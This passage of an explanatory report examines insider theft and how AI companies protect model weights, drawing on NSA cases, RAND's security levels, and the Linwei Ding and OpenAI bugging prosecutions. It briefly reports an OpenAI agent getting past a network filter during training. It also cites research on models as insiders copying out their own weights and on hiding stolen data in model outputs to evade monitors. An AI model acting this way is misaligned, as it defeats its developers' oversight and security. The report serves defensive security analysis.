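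On four models, this method caught every simulated theft by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can choose to hide data only where two tokens were almost tied. The table shows the results for this attacker at the highest theft rate tested on each model, in runs of 250 replies.

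| Model | Hidden bits per token | Thefts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models use only a selected part of their weights for each token, as Mistral Large 4 does. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the others, which made the thief's mismatches easier to hide. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this design caused the difference, and all four have far fewer than a trillion parameters.

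Even where the method failed, the theft was slow. At 0.03 bits per token, one terabyte would need about 260 trillion tokens. A service sending 5,000 words a day to each of 100 million customers would take more than a year to leak that much if every reply carried stolen data, or about a month if the data were first compressed fourteenfold.

A small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 6,000 words, to leak. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect secrets of this size. This matters for weights too, because a thief who already had an encrypted backup of them would need only the key to open it.

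Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers on checking text and the one on compressing it, so at least one large developer is working on the problem. Published experiments do not show what any company has installed.

### Routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report covered many ways of stealing weights besides sending them out over a network. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 routes. They fall into nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, and the first two are running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials. RAND included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if enough of the experts it consulted vouched for it.

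It then described five levels of security, which the 2025 paper on checking text summarises by the attackers each one can probably stop.

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.
5. Most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

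Checking outgoing text is meant to help a company that has already dealt with insiders, a third-level threat, move from the third level to the fourth. A company that installed these checks while its staff could still copy weights to portable drives would be adding protections in the wrong order.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the published feasibility scores are rounded averages of their opinions. RAND says its experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

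RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 routes by which these insights could leak and defines five further security levels for protecting them. RAND describes the framework as a tool for working out what a given level of protection would require, and does not tell companies which level to choose.

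Such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation, which is why RAND considers it harder to protect than weights. It also resembles what Martin took much more than weights do. At the prosecutors' ratio of pages per gigabyte, scans of all the paper in his six boxes would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would not stop them all from leaving in one day.

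## What AI companies have noticed and missed

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of how it protects their weights. It was releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out.

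Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, some to prevent theft and others to detect it. Two people must authorise access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software, which should keep out a program like the backdoor in Kaspersky's report. The company also tightened its procedures for changing its systems and limited how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights.

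Two-person approval is the most direct measure against a lone insider such as Harold Martin or Nghia Pho, but it depends on the second person checking the request. If one colleague in ten would approve a request without checking it, a thief who could ask five colleagues would have a 41% chance of finding at least one such person. Recording refusals would make this much riskier, because an honest engineer will rarely be refused four times in a row.

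Anthropic called its outbound limits "preliminary". It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, so they were presumably not yet that low in May 2025. To set the limits, the company also had to work out what data left its systems and how. That knowledge may have been worth nearly as much as the limits, given that the NSA had lost track of its own data transfer agents.

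Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the company's security measures as protection against attackers who do not work for a government. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Pho's case may have involved both government attackers and a sophisticated insider, neither of which was the main target of Anthropic's measures in 2025.

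All of this is the company's own description, and the number of controls does not show that they work, as the audit of the NSA's post-Snowden measures made clear.

### Other developers' accounts

OpenAI gave a similar account in June 2024, saying that access to the stored weights of its research models required approval from more than one person and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic's limits instead restrict how much data can be sent.

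In September 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working through a task by itself, got past a network filter during training. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. But if a filter is the only barrier, nothing slows a theft until someone notices that the filter has failed. A cap on the volume of outgoing data would still apply during that time.

Google DeepMind and Meta published policies in February 2025 that tie stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. The policies are mostly commitments about future models and contain little about the safeguards now running on either company's network. A criminal case provides a much more concrete description of Google's safeguards.

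### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs the supercomputing data centres where the company trains and operates large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accused him of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets in them covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges do not accuse him of taking model weights. A jury later convicted him of stealing the trade secrets, but many of the details below come from the prosecutors' allegations.

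According to the indictment, Google logged what employees did on its network, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Data loss prevention software monitored certain transfers for confidential material. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed logins and badge records. The system alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China.

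Prosecutors had a reason to describe these measures favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work involved them. Ding's lawyers, who had the opposite incentive, told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury sided with the prosecutors, but legally reasonable steps can still fail to detect theft.

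### How he got the files out

Ding copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to his own Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Pasting the text into a new PDF probably worked because monitoring software often recognises a document by its name, its label or a digital fingerprint calculated from the file. The new PDF has a different name and fingerprint, and may have no label. Perez-Lugones allegedly disguised his printing in much the same way, by pasting screenshots.

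Ding moved very little data. In March 2024, the Department of Justice alleged that he had taken more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The government called 105 of the documents trade secrets. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Those pages would take up about 0.2 gigabytes at the ratio of pages to gigabytes that prosecutors used in Martin's case. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per number is about 2,500 times larger. No practical limit on outgoing data would have stopped Ding, who also spread his uploads over almost a year.

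### The alert in December 2023

Google's monitoring did detect one of Ding's uploads. On about 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and by 8 December a Google investigator was asking him about it. The indictment does not explain why Google detected this upload but not the earlier ones. He may have attracted attention by connecting from a country where Google restricted access.

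Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of the work he had done at Google, and that he had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that belonged to the company. He did not disclose the files in his other account or his links to two Chinese companies: Rongshu, which had offered to make him chief technology officer in 2022, and Zhisuan, which he had founded.

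On the day he signed, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office in the United States, for the third time that week, to make it look as though he was working there. Google's location alert compares badge records with network connections, so it might have exposed the deception if Ding had connected from a Chinese address on one of those days. Investigators saw the scans about three weeks later, when they watched the entrance footage. Two-person approval could fail in a similar way, since someone who will scan a friend's badge may also approve his request for a file.

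Google discovered the larger theft because of a public talk. Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November, and Google learned of this on about 29 December. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. This was 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last.

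Google had therefore recorded the theft without noticing it. A search of Ding's history on 8 December would probably have turned up the same uploads, but he kept his access for another three weeks. During that time, according to the Justice Department's account in NDTV Profit, he downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer, even though he had just sworn that he no longer had any of it. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

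Searching the history of everyone who triggers an alert would take a modest amount of work. If Google's monitoring flagged 1% of 160,000 people in a year, and each search took an analyst a full day, the 1,600 searches would keep six or seven analysts busy. This is far less work than reading every log, and it focuses on people who have already given some cause for suspicion.

### The verdict and the appeals

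A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In June Judge Vince Chhabria denied him an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts. The judge wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

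Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while taking the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge's order said nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

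On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Pho's prison term was more than five times as long as Ding's, though he was convicted under a different law.

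The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions of Ding, a former Google engineer, reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, his lawyer said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had invested in it and on three companies linked to that programme.

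### Other engineers who took files

Google had lost files to an engineer before. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on its self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Waymo, the company that took over Google's self-driving project, said in a 2017 lawsuit against Uber that he had downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) in December 2015, shortly before he left. Waymo sued after a parts supplier accidentally sent it an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Here too, information from outside the company's network played a large part in exposing the theft.

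In a more recent and faster-moving dispute, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer named Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. The company said that at a meeting on 14 August he admitted taking files. If so, xAI found out within weeks, but these are claims by one side in a civil lawsuit.

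### Weights that have leaked

None of these cases involves a proven theft of unreleased weights from a leading company's own servers. In the two best-known leaks of weights, the developer had already given someone outside the company a complete copy. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the anonymous message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

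In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was watermarked, and its weights had been rounded to lower precision.

Outbound limits on Meta's or Mistral's servers could not have prevented either leak, because the copies were already elsewhere. The companies found out easily because the leakers published the weights. An intelligence service that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it.

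The two leaks therefore do not settle whether anyone has secretly taken a leading company's unreleased weights. Public announcements cannot settle it either, because a company may miss a theft or choose not to disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal message forum at OpenAI and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

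## The argument from the NSA to AI companies, premise by premise

The cases of Harold Martin and Nghia Pho invite an argument from a stronger organisation to a weaker one. If the NSA could lose so much without noticing, a younger and less guarded company could lose its model weights the same way. In steps, it runs like this:

1. The NSA had at least as much reason and means to notice bulk removal as an AI company has.
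2. Bulk removal went unnoticed at the NSA for years.
3. A copy of a model's weights is no harder to carry out than the material that left the NSA.
4. AI companies watch no more closely at the point where the weights could leave.
5. So an AI company cannot count on noticing the theft of its weights.

One long failure at a well-equipped agency is enough to show that safeguards can fail to detect theft, even if the agency catches most thefts. The argument also assumes that the agency and the company are alike in whatever affects detection, and most of the disagreement is about that.

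### Whose argument it is

These five steps are a reconstruction, because nobody appears to have published them as a single argument, though several writers have made parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists Martin with Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen as people with authorised access who did harm. But it concludes that a government which lets AI models into classified networks should treat the models themselves as possible insiders and monitor them as it monitors cleared staff. One danger it names is a model copying out its own weights.

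RAND's 2024 report on model weights uses government spy cases as evidence about AI companies. Its examples of insiders who were bribed or persuaded are Hanssen, Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and two Navy sailors arrested in 2023 on charges of passing military information to China. All four cases involve a foreign state, and no one has shown that Martin's or Pho's does.

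People also worry about the theft of weights for reasons other than spy cases. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in a 2024 talk that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sets out and then rejects the case made by people who think nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or not without unacceptable sacrifices. Much of that case rests on government failures, such as the theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management, but outsiders carried out that theft.

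### Whether the NSA was better placed to notice

The NSA plainly had the motive to protect its secrets, and RAND's five security levels for AI companies give a rough measure of its means. RAND asks for protection equivalent to the government's rules for Top Secret compartmented information only at the fifth and highest level, which it said in 2024 nobody could yet reach. Martin and Pho worked under those rules, so on paper the NSA already had one of level five's protections, though that level includes much else.

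The NSA's written security plans are a poor guide to which protections were in place. Auditors checked seven of its post-Snowden measures and found that it had carried out only two effectively. The Intercept's *NSA Theft Suspect Works for Contractor That Sells the Government Tech* (2016) reports that Martin's employer sold the government software for spotting rogue insiders, and that its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, was stressing the product's importance to investors thirteen months before the FBI arrested Martin. Even isolated networks have gaps. Many classified networks automatically test whether they are communicating with the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year.

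If "means" refers to working controls, the argument overstates what the NSA had. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the NSA couldn't get its controls working properly even with a large budget and after a recent scandal, and a company has no obvious reason to expect better results from similar controls. A company might do better with different controls, because it has a few files to protect rather than a whole agency's documents.

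The NSA also had the government's power to vet people, which companies lack. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone at the leading American AI companies is unworkable, because so many of the people they depend on are not citizens. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. That is part of why it calls for two people to approve sensitive operations.

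Vetting did not catch Martin, however. ClearanceJobs' *The Man Who Squirreled Away a Suitcase of NSA Secrets* (2023) asks whether an insider-threat programme would have picked up the anger in his 2007 letter, or whether someone would have explained it away as cynicism. That question matters only if a colleague or manager saw the letter. RAND cites a Defense Department report that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, so apparently nobody had in the other 60% or so.

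### What "bulk" means over twenty years

According to Fortune (2017), US officials said Martin's theft of classified government information may have been the largest in history. Its size remains unknown, but it is much more certain that he removed material for at least 17 years and Pho for about five.

If Martin took a few files a week, no single day's copying would have been unusual enough for monitoring software to flag. But someone who steals a full set of weights copies half a terabyte or more, perhaps all at once. No public evidence shows that the NSA ever missed a single copy of that size.

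A thief could try to take weights as slowly as Martin may have taken documents. RAND describes a possible quota that would let each researcher who needs to run their own code on the weights take out one gigabyte of results a month. A researcher who used his whole quota for theft would need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to remove half a terabyte of weights. If he could first compress them to 150 gigabytes, which nobody has shown to work on a model that large, he would need twelve and a half years, which is less time than Martin spent taking documents.

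By then the model would hardly be worth having. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, training an equally good model four years later would take about a sixty-fourth of the computing. Documents can stay sensitive for much longer, and in 2017 prosecutors charged Martin over one from 1996.

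Slow removal works for documents but mostly fails for weights. The NSA's record is good evidence that removal can go unnoticed for years, but not of how an organisation would respond to one large copy. If a company sets no quota on copying, though, a thief has no reason to be slow, and if he can finish in minutes, it hardly matters that the copying looks unusual.

### Carrying out a copy

An AI model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*. That makes it easier to carry than what Martin took. A trillion-parameter model with its numbers rounded fits on one pocket-sized drive, while his papers alone filled six boxes. RAND raised the possibility that a thief could gain dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights, at least with models that use only some of their weights for each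 piece of text. It did not test this, but it advised companies to set their limits as if the files were at least ten times smaller than they are.

The thief's difficulty comes earlier, in getting hold of the files. From its third level upwards, RAND recommends that nobody, not even an authorised user, be able to read the files directly, so an engineer carrying a drive would have nothing to copy onto it. Staff would instead work through software that returns only the model's answers, on a server that tightly limits how much data it sends out, or in a sealed room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

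Probably no company fully followed this rule when RAND proposed it. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals requires full access to the weights. Extra copies, such as backups, versions saved partway through training and researchers' temporary duplicates, can also be outside the main controls, sometimes without the security team's knowledge.

Other organisations have lost data this way. RAND's examples include an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million people. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through an access token that gave access to more than it should have. Nineteen copies of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would take up the same space. RAND does not report that anyone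 stole the data, but its size did not prevent Microsoft from exposing it.

Weights are therefore easier to carry than Martin's collection and should be harder to reach. How much harder depends on the company's least protected copy, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether companies watch more closely

Linwei Ding's case is the best evidence that they do not. Google had a record of his uploads for 19 months before anyone looked at it. Artie McConnell, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, concludes from the case in his commentary *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026) that insiders get past controls aimed at the edge of the network because they use their own credentials and approved tools. The same was true of Martin and Pho.

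OpenAI did better in a recent case, by its own account. On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching a conference room in its San Francisco offices found a hidden recording device. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to the criminal complaint described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The company said an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had planted it a few days earlier. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

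A few days is far better than 19 months, but the case doesn't show that OpenAI's routine monitoring works. The room had no security camera when the device went in. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, though he wasn't authorized to use it. There is no public sign that this raised an alarm before the search. According to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), OpenAI then used its most advanced models to examine copies of the data on the device.

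None of this directly concerns weights, and companies can fairly answer that they guard weights differently from documents and meeting rooms. Anthropic has described two-person approval and limits on outbound data, and OpenAI has described approval by more than one person. But these are the companies' own descriptions. Only an audit requested by Congress revealed that the NSA couldn't back up its own claims about privileged access, and no comparable audit of an AI company is public.

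A company could also describe its security truthfully and still have few measures aimed at an insider like Martin. RAND's second security level doesn't cover insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about outbound limits, which some thought extremely useful and easy to live with and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. So it is fair to think that companies watch documents no better than the NSA did, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they watch weights any better.

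### Why weights may be easier to watch

Brundage takes the opposing view that companies can protect the weights, though probably not most of their research ideas. The weight files are very large, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most of the researchers who use them. A company can therefore keep them in something like a vault, let questions and answers through a few well-understood channels, and block everything else. He says he has yet to see an argument that this is impossible.

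At the third level of RAND's recommendations, for example, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with capped output. At most 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy, and the company records it. The company can then keep a complete list of the copies that should exist and investigate any others. Martin alone had multiple copies of one leadership briefing, and nobody at the NSA could have kept such a list for it.

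Having so few people to watch also means fewer false alarms. In the imaginary agency of 30,000, wrongly flagging 1% of honest staff produced about 300 false alerts a day. Among 20 people who can copy weights, the same error rate would produce about one a week, so an analyst could spend a whole day on each alert and phone the person's manager. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has any reason to open, to expose anyone who accesses it. Many of its experts thought such traps ineffective.

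Brundage supports his case with two things people have protected well, nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure much of the world's online commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Neither example is a close match for model weights. A stolen warhead leaves an empty space, unlike copied weights. A key is tiny and can stay inside one device, whereas a company may have to spread its weights across thousands of chips in several data centres. The comparisons do show that people will put up with very inconvenient security for decades when the stakes are high enough.

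A vault of this kind might also make detecting theft less important. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on how much data can leave the area holding the weights, intended to prevent theft even when other security measures fail. If the limit works, a company could fail to detect an intruder and still lose very little.

Brundage argues about what companies could build. He concedes that their current security will not stop sophisticated state attackers, and the group behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. His case is a good reason to reject the claim that weights are always as easy to take as documents, but it does not show that any company has built the vault.

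### An administrator with a portable drive

Suppose the administrator of an AI company's backup storage is allowed to read every file on it and can enter the server room. With a one-terabyte drive in her pocket, she could copy a set of weights rounded to lower precision in about nine minutes.

Neither outbound limits nor checks on outgoing text would stop her, because nothing crosses the network. The access log records that her account read the backup, as it does whenever she tests one. She is among the few people the company watches, but that helps only if someone asks why she read that file that day, and she can plausibly answer that she was testing the backup.

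Encryption would stop her if somebody else held the key, because the data she took home would be unreadable. But experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people emergency access to all the keys, which they called "break glass" access. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses so many other defences. An administrator is the kind of person who might have it.

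The company could also try to stop anyone from copying the weights to a drive. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and banning phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines. It also recommends guards and digital systems at every entrance, so that no one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval. Thiergart and colleagues would require two fully vetted people to be present in the secure area at all times. The NSA also had a two-person rule, but compliance was poor.

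Their draft would also make portable drives more common, because it limits outgoing data so tightly that any large transfer between secure sites has to travel on encrypted physical media. Someone would sometimes carry a full set of weights out of the building with authorization, and the guards would have to tell that drive from hers. The company would therefore have to track its drives as carefully as its copies of the weights.

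An administrator at a company that relies on logs and limits on outbound traffic can take the weights and will probably have left before anyone reads the log. She would need an accomplice if somebody else held the keys, the ports were sealed and a second person in the room was paying attention. Weights are few and easy to count, but that doesn't protect them from her unless the company also secures its doors, drives and keys.

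### The thieves nobody has found

Any lesson from Martin and Pho comes only from people who were caught, and both were caught in unusual ways. Martin was discovered through strange messages to a Russian company, and Pho possibly through an Israeli break-in at the same company. The known cases probably leave out thieves whose stolen secrets never reached anyone else, and those thefts would have gone undetected longest.

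The public record also leaves out successes. If a guard finds a memory stick in an employee's bag on the first day of a theft and the agency quietly dismisses the employee, the public may never hear about it. Because the record omits both undetected thefts and those caught early and handled quietly, nobody can use it to calculate how often the NSA detects theft.

That doesn't defeat the argument, which needs only one example of a theft that went undetected for a long time, not a measure of how often this happens. There is no basis for saying that insiders usually escape detection, or that they usually don't. The same is true of AI companies. As Brundage points out, a company might suffer a break-in that the public never learns about, and face no consequences.

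### No foreign service

Nobody has shown that either man was working for a foreign government. *NSA Contractor Who Allegedly Stole Top Secret Info 'More Weirdo Than Whistleblower'* (Ross, Meek and colleagues, ABC News, 2016) reported that senior officials were describing Martin in those words the day after his case became public. A company worried about spies could therefore think it has little to learn from the two cases.

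That is right in one respect. A spy has to meet or message someone, may receive money, and eventually has to hand something over, and each of these gives investigators a chance to find him. Someone who only hoards documents at home gives them almost none. Ding was caught because of a talk he gave to investors in Beijing. Someone stealing weights for a foreign state might therefore be easier to catch than Martin was, provided that somebody is watching the thief's contacts. The NSA could ask the FBI and allied governments to do that, while a private company mostly has to wait for them to get in touch.

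In other respects the two cases are more worrying because neither man had a foreign employer. Martin left secret papers on the back seat of his car, and Pho may have installed pirated software on the computer where he kept his files. If people that careless could go on for years, someone with training and a plan should have little trouble getting the material out of the building. Professional spies such as Montes have also gone undetected for a long time. RAND adds that a foreign service can recruit people who would never knowingly spy, because it need not tell them whom they are really helping.

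A spy would also have fewer chances to make a mistake, since he might have to take a model's weights out only once, while Martin may have walked past the guards with stolen material hundreds of times. On balance, the fact that neither man is known to have had a foreign employer strengthens the case that an insider can get material out unnoticed, but weakens any claim about how long he would remain unnoticed afterwards.

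### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The final step of the argument is that an AI company cannot count on noticing a theft. This could mean that the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nobody has taken anything, or, more strongly, that theft cannot be detected.

The weak conclusion needs only three premises: material left the NSA for years without any known alarm, at least one copy of the weights could leave by a route the company doesn't watch well, and the company has not shown otherwise. The first is well established. Whether the NSA was better equipped than an AI company hardly matters. If the NSA's controls were excellent, then even excellent controls can fail to raise an alarm, and if they were poor, the company has to show that its own are not.

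The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that no theft occurred if a theft would have been more likely to set one off. Suppose a company, before checking its alarms, estimates a 5% chance that someone copied its weights this year, and its alarms never go off by mistake. The table shows what that estimate should become after a year without an alarm.

| Chance that a theft would set off an alarm | Chance that there was a theft, after a silent year |
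|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

A year with no sign of theft is strong evidence that the weights are safe if the company's detection is very good, but it should barely change the company's mind if detection is poor. A company that reports no sign of theft therefore tells the public very little unless it also explains how it knows it would have seen one.

An AI company could test its detection by staging thefts. RAND's recommendations include giving outside testers employee credentials and, at the fourth security level, repeatedly trying to get the weights out by automated and manual means. Catching all of twenty staged thefts would be good evidence that detection works, but a system that catches only 86% of such thefts would still catch all twenty about 5% of the time. The tests would also cover only the methods the testers had thought of.

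The strong conclusion requires all four premises to be true in a more extreme form. The NSA's controls would have to have been unable to detect the removals even when working properly, but the auditors found that many of those controls were not in place. The agency would have to have missed single large copies as well as small ones. Weights would have to be as easy to take as documents, however a company stores them. And companies would have to be unable to watch more closely even if they tried.

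There is good evidence against nearly all of that. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, and Google found them once it looked. The method that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested caught every simulated thief who didn't know the random seed. Even Bill Evanina, the counterintelligence official, said in the Claims Journal interview only that security controls will never catch every insider or hacker, not that they catch nobody.

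OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied out model weights, source code or customer data. This is stronger evidence against theft than a year in which no theft was detected, because investigators knew whose records to search, which is how Google found the rest of what Ding had taken. It isn't proof, because those records might not show a copy made onto a portable drive.
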